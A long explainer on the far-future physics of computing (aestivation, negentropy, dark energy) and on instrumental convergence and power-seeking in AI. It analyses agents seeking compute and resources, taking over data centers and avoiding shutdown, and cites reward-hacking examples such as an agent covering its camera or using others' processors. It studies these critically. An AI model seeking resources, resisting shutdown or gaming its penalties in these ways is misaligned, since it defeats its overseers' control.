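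New observations could break the cycle, but the machine would need blank memory to record them, and Krauss and Starkman argue that any civilization can collect only a finite amount of information. Dyson had already worried that an immortal society with a finite memory would have to erase its own past. He suggested storing information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which the society could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The memory's capacity would then grow with the logarithm of time. But if the expansion keeps accelerating, stars that drift apart eventually disappear behind the horizon.

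### Sleeping until the universe is colder

If there is a lowest temperature, a civilization might do best to save its energy until the universe reaches it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes this as an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe. The paper calls it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. On this view, civilizations spread out long ago, secured their resources and went dormant.

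Empty space is now at 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. As the universe expands, this radiation cools in proportion to e^(−Ht) until it drops below the horizon's temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Space will then be 10³⁰ times colder than today, and a joule will erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this will take about 1.4 trillion years, although their formula, (1/H) ln 10³⁰, gives about 1.0 trillion. They calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy at that point, would power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

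A civilization could not get the full factor of 10³⁰ in any reasonable time, because the faster it computes, the warmer its computers get. The table is based on figures from Sandberg and colleagues, who considered a civilization 160 million light-years in radius that slowly converts the ordinary matter of a supercluster, a large group of galaxies, into energy.

| Working temperature | Bits erased | Compared with 2.7 K |
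|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K, as today | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 |
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, finishing within 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million times |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 7 × 10¹¹⁴ | 10³⁰ times |

The second row is for a civilization that has to finish before its protons decay, if protons decay at all. Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ bits for this case, but the power, time and temperature they state imply about 10⁹⁰. For a civilization without this deadline, they consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic than the lowest temperature, because near that temperature it would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. The practical gain from waiting is therefore much smaller than 10³⁰, though still enormous.

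### Why waiting may gain nothing

Charles Bennett, who had worked out how a reversible computer can clear its memory, replied with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They objected that the resource needed for erasure is negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is how far a system is from its most disordered state, measured in bits. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy at any time, whatever the temperature of outer space.

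For example, take two identical blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, each of which needs one joule to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine can use the flow of heat between them to move disorder out of a computer's memory and into the blocks, until both are at 250 K. Their entropy has then risen by

ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 0.446 joules per kelvin,

which corresponds to 4.7 × 10²² erased bits. The temperature of space doesn't appear in this calculation. The blocks also still contain all their heat, so the civilization can use it again when space is colder.

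Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the disorder must go into the background radiation, where each erasure takes more energy if the background is warm. But the present universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, such as hot stars and cold planets, that can also absorb disorder. A civilization can use this matter first and compute now without giving up the later bonus. According to the reply, the bonus may be real, but it is not a reason to sleep.

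Bennett and colleagues found that waiting pays only after a civilization has met two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy, and it must have used up every difference within that matter. The only difference left is then between its matter and the colder background. If C is the heat capacity of the matter and β is the ratio of the two temperatures, this difference can erase

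N = (C / k ln 2)(β − 1 − ln β)

bits. Suppose the background cools to a tenth of the matter's temperature. A civilization that waits until then erases 6.7 units of C/(k ln 2). One that uses the difference in ten equal steps along the way, cooling its matter each time, erases only 0.29. With smaller and smaller steps, the total falls toward zero.

Even then, a civilization that could get more matter could avoid waiting by building an insulated container and trapping some of the background radiation inside. The trapped radiation can absorb disorder from the computer's memory, and because it can't escape, the civilization can reverse the transfer later, which it couldn't do if it released the disorder into open space. Cold, inert matter that supplies no energy is therefore still useful as the walls of a container. For this reason, Bennett and colleagues concluded that the cooling of space gives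 a civilization another reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

There are also reasons to do so early, because starlight escaping into space uses up negentropy that nobody can recover, and the expansion of the universe carries other galaxies out of reach. But Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a typical star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light, so a civilization that could turn matter entirely into energy would lose little by leaving the stars alone for a while.

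The rebuttal is convincing about the present universe, but its account of the far future is less certain. Bennett and colleagues treated the background radiation as an unlimited cold reservoir and ignored other effects of the universe's expansion, such as the thinning of that radiation. They say a more realistic model might undermine both their argument and the one they criticize.

### How far colonization could reach

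In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilization could use the resources of a single solar system to send self-copying probes to a sizable part of the visible universe. The probes would build everything else from local material, so the first launch could be small compared with what it eventually secured. The next table, based on figures from Sandberg and colleagues, shows how far the probes could get at three speeds, in today's distances.

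| Speed of the probes | Reach in light-years | Mass within reach | Compared with one supercluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 4.0 billion | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ kg | 1,900 times |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ kg | 13,000 times |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 2.3 × 10⁵² kg | 69,000 times |

About 85% of this mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, and less than 1% is in stars.

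For probes near the speed of light, each year of delay in launching shrinks the volume they can reach by only about one part in five billion. But the losses add up, and in about 100 billion years our local group of galaxies will be cut off from all others. An aestivating civilization would therefore have to expand before it went to sleep.

Whether distant galaxies are worth having depends on what the civilization values. Colonies beyond the local supercluster would eventually lose contact with one another permanently. That makes them nearly worthless if the goal is knowledge that everyone shares, but it doesn't matter if the goal is as many happy lives as possible. A civilization could try to bring the matter together instead. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this could give one supercluster about 2,700 times its original mass, but only 7.7% of the mass within reach would arrive, because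 the rest would be used as fuel. The engines would be visible across the universe, and astronomers have seen nothing like them.

### Is dark energy constant?

Several of these limits depend on dark energy staying constant, and since 2025 there has been more reason to doubt that it does. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. As space expands, that density stays constant if w is exactly −1, falls if w is greater than −1, and rises if w is less than −1. Dark energy can speed up the expansion only while w is below −1/3.

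The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. Sound waves in the early universe left a typical spacing between galaxies, which serves as a ruler. In March 2025 the DESI team published results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (Space Daily, 2026). Combined with measurements of the background radiation, these results favored a changing w over a constant one by 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation this large about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ, or about one in two million, before they claim a discovery.

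The result also depends on a type of supernova that always reaches nearly the same brightness, so its apparent brightness shows how far away it is. *Calibration-independent consistency test of BAO and SNIa data* (2026) lists the original results for three supernova catalogs, and *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) gives the results after the catalogs' teams reanalyzed them.

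| Supernova catalog combined with DESI and the background radiation | Original result | After reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The strongest result became weaker, but the three combinations now agree. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats this agreement as stronger evidence against constant dark energy. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) more cautiously calls the evidence an indication that depends on the dataset, and warns that an error of a few percent in the relative brightness of near and distant supernovae could look like a change in dark energy. The cautious reading seems better, because all three combinations use the same DESI map and so are not independent. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, September 2026) tested five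 formulas for how w might change and found evidence against constant dark energy at between 2.1σ and 3.7σ.

More recent results have not settled the matter. A catalog of almost 3,000 supernovas also shows a deviation, though in a slightly different direction (Space.com, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). The final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). Schilling mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse (*Dark energy could be fading*, 2026).

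One fit to the data puts w at about −0.80 today and at −1.16 when distances in the universe were half as large. If w kept rising in the same way, it would pass −1/3 once distances had grown another 65%, and the expansion of the universe would stop accelerating. But the fit describes only the past, and no observation yet shows whether the trend will continue.

### Which limits would survive

The next table compares constant dark energy with dark energy that fades until the acceleration ends, and with dark energy that becomes denser.

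| | Constant | Fades away | Becomes denser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event horizon | About 14 billion light-years away | None | Moves closer |
| Lowest natural temperature | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | None | Rises with time |
| Ceiling of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits | Applies | Does not apply | Much lower |
| Reach of colonization | Shrinks with delay | Keeps growing | Shrinks faster |
| Bits erased per bit of negentropy | One | One | One |

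Dark energy could also thin out slowly without ending the acceleration, for instance if w stayed at −0.8. There would still be an event horizon, but the expansion rate and the horizon's temperature would keep falling. The 10¹²⁰ limit would no longer apply, although a civilization could still reach only a finite amount of matter.

If dark energy becomes denser, computing early is more productive than waiting. Krauss and Starkman found that with w = −1.2, computing where the energy is found could be up to 10¹⁰ times as productive as first bringing the energy back to a central location, because the horizon warms up during the trip. A collapsing universe would also limit the time available for computing, and Dyson found no way to fit an infinite number of thoughts into such a universe.

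If dark energy fades, Dyson's scheme no longer faces a lowest temperature, but the objection about alarm clocks remains. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system has some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backup copies, which would take an unlimited supply of material. Krauss and Starkman argue that no civilization could collect that much, even without dark energy. A machine that scoops up matter covers a limited volume each year, and as the universe expands, that volume contains less and less matter. Gravity can pull in matter from farther away, but the expansion eventually outruns it. If they are right, energy, memory and the number of distinct computations are finite with or without an event horizon. This argument depends on what machines in the distant future could do, so it is less secure than a limit set by the speed of light.

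## A machine asked to make 32 paperclips

Physics would allow far more computing than anyone has today, but an agent will seek it only if the results matter to its goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to acquire resources, including computing power, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. In 2012 Bostrom refined this into his argument about shared instrumental goals, the instrumental convergence thesis. His most extreme example is a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips.

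### Why a finished job may not end the work

Bostrom pointed out that a machine that has made its 32 paperclips could still use extra resources, including computing power, to verify that the paperclips exist and meet the specifications. Then it could run another batch of tests to check that the first had missed nothing, and so on. Each batch would be worth much less than the one before, but the machine would keep testing and acquiring resources for the tests as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

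Bostrom made a similar argument about an agent that cares only about its home planet. Such an agent could use computers elsewhere to work out better ways of using the planet's resources, and it could build ever stronger defenses around it. With self-copying probes, gathering the material for this would take few resources beyond those needed for the first successful launch, so Bostrom concluded that the agent might keep expanding indefinitely despite steeply declining returns.

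In an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI turns the Earth into supercomputers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. That AI needs the computers to do its task, whereas the paperclip machine has already done its task and would use more computers only to reduce its remaining doubt about whether it succeeded.

### How many checks are worth making

Suppose success is worth 1 to the machine and failure 0, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that something is wrong with the paperclips. Each check, together with any repair it leads to, halves that chance. The kth check therefore raises the machine's expected utility by

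10⁻⁶ / 2ᵏ.

If a check uses up a billionth of the goal's value, it is worth making as long as this gain is larger than 10⁻⁹, so 2ᵏ must be less than 1,000. Since 2⁹ is 512 and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the machine stops after nine checks. The next table shows what happens when a check uses up larger or smaller fractions of the goal's value.

| Cost of a check, as a share of the goal's value | Checks made | Remaining doubt |
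|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0 | 1 in a million |
| One billionth | 9 | 2 in a billion |
| One trillionth | 19 | 2 in a trillion |
| Nothing | No limit | Shrinks toward zero |

Making each check a thousand times cheaper adds only ten more checks, because each one halves the remaining doubt. If checks cost nothing, the machine never stops, because some doubt always remains. It also never stops for good if the cost keeps falling toward zero, as with the falling price of rented compute, but any lower limit above zero eventually ends the checking.

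The assumption that checking has no downside for the machine is more plausible than it sounds. Electricity costs the machine's owner money, but the machine's goal covers only paperclips. A check works against that goal only if it puts the paperclips at risk, for instance by bending one, or uses resources that could protect them better in some other way. If the goal also gave slight weight to something else, the machine would stop checking once pursuing that was worth more than another check.

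The example also assumes that each check can catch errors the earlier ones missed. If the machine's only camera is faulty, looking through it a thousand more times doesn't help.

Acquiring the resources must also be safe. Removing all doubt would gain the machine only a millionth of the goal's value, so if taking over a data center had even a one-in-100,000 chance of leading people to scrap the paperclips, the machine would do better to leave it alone. Bostrom's strongest claims about expansion concern a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition, which would face less of this risk.

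Endless checking doesn't require an ever larger computer either, because a single computer could run the checks one after another. At this rate, a hundred checks would reduce the doubt to less than one in 10³⁶. The case for growth therefore depends more on defenses and backups than on recounting the paperclips.

### Advice, rivals and delay

Besides agents that have reliable advice or find thinking too demanding, Bostrom's exceptions include agents that would need a lot of resources to expand, which may do better to spend those resources on their goals. They also include agents that start late, which may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. But competitors can also give an agent a reason to claim resources early, and Bostrom wrote that we don't fully understand how such strategic considerations would change his argument.

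He expected an agent to value greater intelligence very highly in at least one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. The paperclip machine might be able to become the first superintelligence, but its goal is bounded.

Expansion may also continue if an agent discounts the future, meaning that it values a benefit less the later it comes. Bostrom argued that the agent would discount the resources it uses later as well. Suppose the agent discounts by 1% a year, and a probe uses one unit of resources and brings in three units 50 years later. At launch, those three units are worth 3 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.8, which is more than the one unit used. If the launch is still 1,000 years away, the agent multiplies both values by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the benefit is still worth 1.8 times the resources used.

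Discounting can still prevent expansion from starting. At 3% a year, the three units are worth only 0.65 at launch, so the agent never sends a probe. Bostrom's reply also depends on where the probes start. If every probe had to leave from home and bring resources back, the delay would grow with the distance. Even if each probe brought back a thousand times the resources used to make and launch it, an agent discounting at 1% a year would stop about 340 light-years out. Self-copying probes avoid this problem because each new one starts at the frontier and uses material found there, which would have taken almost as long to send home.

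### A proof about taking resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent decides what to do in each region and how to split its resources among them. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total.

The main results are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a way of taking resources from a region that pays back whatever it uses. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve in the other regions without this region's resources, and v the result it can achieve with them. Let d be the most that the state of the region itself could matter to the agent. If

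v > u + d,

then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. If the agent doesn't care about the region at all, d is zero, and any improvement elsewhere is enough. But if the extra resources don't improve anything, the proof shows only that taking them can be part of an optimal plan. Leaving them alone may be just as good.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, and spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the bits in some region don't count toward that goal and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent destroys all the bits in that region, or all but one.

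The result depends on the agent wanting as many 1s as possible. Suppose it wants only 32 and already has 20, and there is a separate region of a million bits that it doesn't care about. It can burn 12 of those bits to make the 12 missing 1s, and then it has no reason to burn the other 999,988. Doubt could make it continue, but the agent in this model has none because it knows exactly what every plan will lead to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe this as practically assuming omniscience.

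The proof assumes an agent that already knows the best plan and so has no need to calculate. It therefore covers energy and matter, but not the use of computing power to find better answers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that only agents with limited reasoning may have a reason to acquire computing power, and leave this to future work.

The model is more useful against the claim that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space has more resources. An agent that always benefits from more energy can take the sunlight both in space and on Earth. It would spare the Earth only if it cared enough about what happened there, or if taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. In the model, it would also trade with people only while trading gained it more than taking by force.

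### Counting the goals that favor more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals would give an agent a reason to keep its options open. The agent is in a world with a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. Each action moves it to another state, which may depend partly on chance. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and the agent follows the best strategy for that goal.

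Suppose the agent can spend the rest of time in one of three states: a library, a workshop or shutdown. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. If it had 99 places to go instead of two, and every state had a different reward, staying on would be better in 99% of the arrangements.

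Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and some of them match all the futures another action leads to, once we swap the names of some states. If the agent can reach those futures only through these two actions, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favor the first action as favor the second. A related theorem implies that agents that maximize their average reward over all time tend to avoid being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

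They define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could achieve from it across many goals. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks gets 2/3, and one that can choose among n states gets n/(n + 1). The hundredth option adds only about 0.0001. The theorems therefore show that more goals are better served by having more options than by having fewer, but not that an agent would give up much to gain another one.

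Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would accumulate resources if they cared almost as much about the distant future as about the present. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most goals.

Suppose the model gives the paperclip machine a reward of 1 in every state with 32 good paperclips. The machine may want to stay on in case something happens to the paperclips later, but it never needs to check them, because it always knows what state the world is in. Turner and colleagues leave agents with incomplete information to future work, so neither proof covers the doubt in Bostrom's example.

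### Desires chosen at random

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies what a superintelligence would do if we knew nothing about its desires. Its model gives each way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others. If the superintelligence has only two options and their expected consequences differ, such as taking over a data center or leaving it alone, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

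When there are more than two options, or several decisions in a row, some choices become more likely than others. Gallow found that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, acts that keep its present desires unchanged. It is also more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose the agent sees five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It has only a 20% chance of liking the first prize best, so it has an 80% chance of waiting.

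However, an option that leaves more choices for later can still be dangerous. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires can be more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

Gallow found no general bias toward acquiring resources or becoming more intelligent. Greater intelligence may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. If Gallow is right, we have no reason to expect an agent to seek more computing power when we don't know its goal.

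Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. The paperclip example supports his point, because the checks have no cost only if the machine wants nothing it would have to give up.

But Gallow's random desires differ greatly from the goals people give to machines. The paperclip machine places the same value on every outcome with 32 good paperclips, whatever else happens. In Gallow's model, the chance that any two outcomes have exactly the same value is zero. Most details of the world usually don't affect whether an ordinary task succeeds, so the same resources can help bring about many acceptable outcomes. Gallow's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that almost any conceivable goal would lead an agent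 to seek more computing, but much weaker evidence about the goals people are likely to choose. Gallow also concludes that we need to study what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

### How far an agent would go

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the thesis combines claims that need separate support. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, or that those who do will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, more money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

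He also objects to drawing conclusions from the number of goals that favor an action. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in Turner's model with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around and count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that at least as many arrangements of rewards favor entering it as favor staying out. Designers could then make an agent safe by giving it a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being shut down, we can learn little about what it will do from the number of states.

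This objection is convincing. The paperclip machine wouldn't prefer Dreamland to shutdown just because the sheep came in a million colors. We have to know which differences between states matter to the agent, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would interpret their instructions as literally as the paperclip machine does. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognize an unacceptable shortcut, but its answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would behave with real resources.

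Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, pointed out that designers could make the agent in the universe of bits care a great deal about the region where people live. It would then move resources into that region rather than take them out. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already shown that even an agent that cares about a region fills it with 1s and burns the other bits, whatever the people there want. Designers would also have to make the agent care about people's wishes.

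*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more limited defense of the thesis. The paper argues that the idea that power is useful for many goals is partly right, but proves that no measure of power based on this idea can rank all of an agent's options. For example, a data center is better for some goals and a factory for others, so we can't use the thesis to predict which one an agent will choose. The thesis is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since controlling every data center and every factory would help with either kind of goal. This condition fits Bostrom's superintelligence without rivals much better than it fits an AI system that could rent one more server.

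Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. His arguments don't rule out the weaker claim that an agent could want more computing than its owner allows without coming close to disempowering humanity. Even that would make an AI system's demand for computing a practical problem. Gallow's result is also evidence against the weaker claim, but only for agents with random desires.

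### Machines that stop at "good enough"

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could accept any plan that was good enough instead of looking for the best one. A paperclip machine that needed only a 99.9% chance of success could stop without making any checks, because it starts with a 99.9999% chance.

But this rule allows the machine to stop without requiring it to. A plan that takes over every data center on Earth to recount the paperclips has a better than 99.9% chance of success, so it also satisfies the rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a machine could meet its target by building a second, powerful machine that looks for the best plan. The designers would need another rule to make the first machine choose the simpler plan.

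A deadline would help in a similar way. If the machine's goal is to have 32 good paperclips at noon tomorrow, nothing it does after noon can change whether it succeeded. It could still try to acquire resources before noon, and a powerful machine might do a great deal in that time.

Thorstad suggests limiting the agent's utility so that no amount of success is worth more than some maximum. The paperclip machine already has such a limit, because making 32 good paperclips gives it a utility of 1 and nothing gives it more. The limit makes it unwilling to take large risks for a tiny gain, but doesn't stop it from making checks that have no downside for it.

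A penalty for using resources does stop the checks. If each check reduces the machine's utility by a billionth, the machine stops after nine, as in the first example. But a fixed penalty may have no effect when the goal is unlimited. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and each extra unit of computing lets it make two more. If the penalty for each unit is worth one paperclip, the machine still comes out one ahead, so it keeps expanding. A penalty worth three paperclips would stop it from using any extra computing. The penalty therefore works best when the goal is also limited.

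Thorstad also proposes multiplying the value of each act by the probability that people would not consider it catastrophic. If an ordinary plan had a probability of almost exactly 1 and taking over a data center had a probability of 0.99999, the takeover would lose about ten times as much value as the paperclip machine could gain by removing all doubt. But the rule would also favor acts that people wrongly considered harmless.

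All of these designs depend on measuring the right thing. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few dry tomato plants in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. A machine penalized for using its own processors could similarly run its checks on someone else's.

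## A civilization that runs minds on its computers

The paperclip machine would use extra computing only to check or protect something else. A civilization could instead value what its computers run, such as minds with lives worth living. More computing would then be valuable even if it never improved another answer, because each additional mind would be good in itself. If the millionth mind is worth as much as the first, the civilization has a linear goal. This depends on whether a computer program can have conscious experiences, which philosophers dispute.

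### How many lives a star could run

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to put a number on those lives. He assumed that simulating a human brain takes at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, and used Bradbury's estimate that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, so it could run

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

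minds at once. If each one lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. Even without simulated minds, at ten billion people per star, the loss is more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Getting 10⁴² operations per second from the Sun's output wouldn't require exotic machines. Computers would need to do 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, only about twice what Ho and colleagues expect from the best conventional transistors, counting 8-bit operations.

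Bostrom concluded that a small risk of losing everything matters far more than a short delay, because galaxies last for billions of years. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable volume out of reach, that reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

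The argument requires that a happy life doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, or because it comes later. Bostrom thought the conclusion would still hold if both conditions were weakened somewhat. A civilization might also value diversity, which probably gets harder to increase as the population grows, but it would still want many more lives as long as each one counted fully toward a significant part of its goal.

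### Turning compute into welfare

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being than humans out of the same resources. Some of these concern cost. A mind that needs 10¹⁷ operations per second would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would use roughly $60,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. With the best conventional transistors, the bill would be about $300. Software is also easy to copy, so the population of digital minds could grow as fast as the hardware.

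A mind could also use more compute to run faster and fit more experience into each year. At first, doubling the hardware would nearly double the speed, but further gains would take disproportionately more resources as the hardware approached its limits. The civilization could then start another mind instead. It is less clear whether a faster mind would have more welfare in a year. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts by the clock or how long it seems to last.

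The best size for a mind depends on how welfare grows with the computing it uses. Suppose a mind that uses s units has a welfare of sᵃ. A civilization with R units can run R/s such minds, so its total welfare is

(R/s) × sᵃ = R × sᵃ⁻¹.

If a mind's welfare equals the square root of its compute, 100 units of compute can run 100 small minds with a total welfare of 100, or one large mind with a welfare of 10. The civilization should then build the smallest minds that have any welfare, and total welfare grows in proportion to compute. If welfare instead equals the square of compute, one large mind has a welfare of 10,000, and doubling the compute quadruples the total. Communication delays would limit how large a single mind could usefully become. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a strange coincidence if the best size were that of a human mind.

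If well-being means getting what one wants, designers could make minds that are very easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. A civilization that wants as many satisfied minds as possible still has a linear goal, even if each mind's own goal is satiable.

### A gamble that doubles everything or loses it

We can compare linear and satiable goals using a bet. An agent with resources r can take a bet that doubles them with probability p and otherwise leaves it with nothing. For a linear agent, the bet is worth p × 2r and refusing is worth r, so it accepts whenever p is above 50%.

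For a satiable agent, we can use the utility function 1 − e^(−r/k), which rises from 0 toward a ceiling of 1. The constant k sets how soon the agent is sated. When r equals k, the agent has 63% of the most it could ever get. It accepts the gamble if

p(1 − e^(−2r/k)) > 1 − e^(−r/k).

The bracket on the left equals (1 − e^(−r/k))(1 + e^(−r/k)), so the condition simplifies to

p > 1 / (1 + e^(−r/k)).

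| Resources | Share of the maximum value | Chance the agent requires |
|---|---|---|
| k/100 | 1% | 50.25% |
| k/10 | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| k | 63% | 73% |
| 5k | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10k | 99.995% | 99.995% |

A satiable agent far below its ceiling therefore behaves almost like a linear one. If k is the Sun's whole output, an agent that uses all the sunlight reaching the Earth has less than a two-billionth of k, and the chance it requires exceeds 50% by only about a hundred-millionth of a percentage point. To predict how much computing an agent will seek, we need to know where its ceiling is as well as whether it has one.

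Repeating the gamble makes this more worrying. At a 55% chance of winning, an agent that starts with k/100 keeps accepting until it has 0.32k, which takes five wins in a row. It has a 5% chance of getting there without losing everything. A linear agent never stops. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in 156,000, although its expected resources by then are 6.7 times what it started with.

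This creates a difficulty for Bostrom's advice to utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total welfare. He summed it up as minimizing existential risk, which works when taking a risk could gain only a little time. But a utilitarian offered a 51% chance of doubling the future should accept a 49% risk of ending it.

A small linear component can also take over a mostly satiable goal. Suppose a civilization's utility is

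0.99(1 − e^(−r/k)) + 0.01r/k.

With 10k, the civilization requires a 92% chance of winning before it will gamble, because the satiable part is nearly at its maximum and the linear part is still small. With 1,000k, the linear part is ten times as large as the satiable part, so the civilization requires only a 52.4% chance.

A satiable goal and a linear one are easier to satisfy together than two linear goals. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving humans 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the other 99.99%. A utilitarian loses only 0.01% of the best possible outcome, while humans may get more than 90% of the benefit of owning everything. With the utility function above, humans reach 90% of their ceiling at 2.3k, which this split gives them if total resources are at least 23,000k. They consider it harder to keep either side from later taking the other's share.

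### Is there a ceiling on value?

In an online discussion, the philosopher William MacAskill argued from common sense that there may be a ceiling on how much value a future can have. He imagined a future with a very large, free and happy population, no war and a restored Earth. This society never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the number of stars settled, this future has less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. Someone who values futures this way should be willing to trade it for a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around every star, with near-certain extinction otherwise.

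MacAskill found this the most troubling implication of classical utilitarianism. He also thought it wrong to accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large. A linear agent would take that gamble because 10% of 20 is 2, or twice the current size. In his view, the society in the solar system would already be more than halfway to the ceiling. With our utility function, an agent exactly halfway there would need a two-thirds chance of success to risk everything for double its resources, and a 50% chance to risk everything for all 10²² stars.

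Another argument comes from a famous puzzle about gambling, the St. Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. For a linear agent, the expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. The agent should pay any finite price to play. Yet every possible prize is finite, so whatever it wins, it would give up the prize and pay extra to play again. An agent with a ceiling avoids this. If k is 1,000 units, the game is worth only about 10 units to it.

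A linear agent could avoid the paradox by replying that nobody can pay unlimited prizes in a universe with finite resources, but only if it were certain of that. The finite limits on future computing depend partly on assumptions about dark energy and distant technology, and even a small chance that those assumptions are wrong could bring back the paradox.

The main argument against a ceiling is that any particular one seems arbitrary. If a trillion happy people are worth having, it is hard to see why another trillion with equally good lives should be worth almost nothing. Common sense may also be a poor guide to numbers as large as 10²², because nobody can picture them. MacAskill acknowledged that views on which extra lives count for less have serious problems too, and said he was not happy with any view. He added that even with a ceiling, far more value could be at stake in the long future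 than in the present century.

### When a large world makes value linear again

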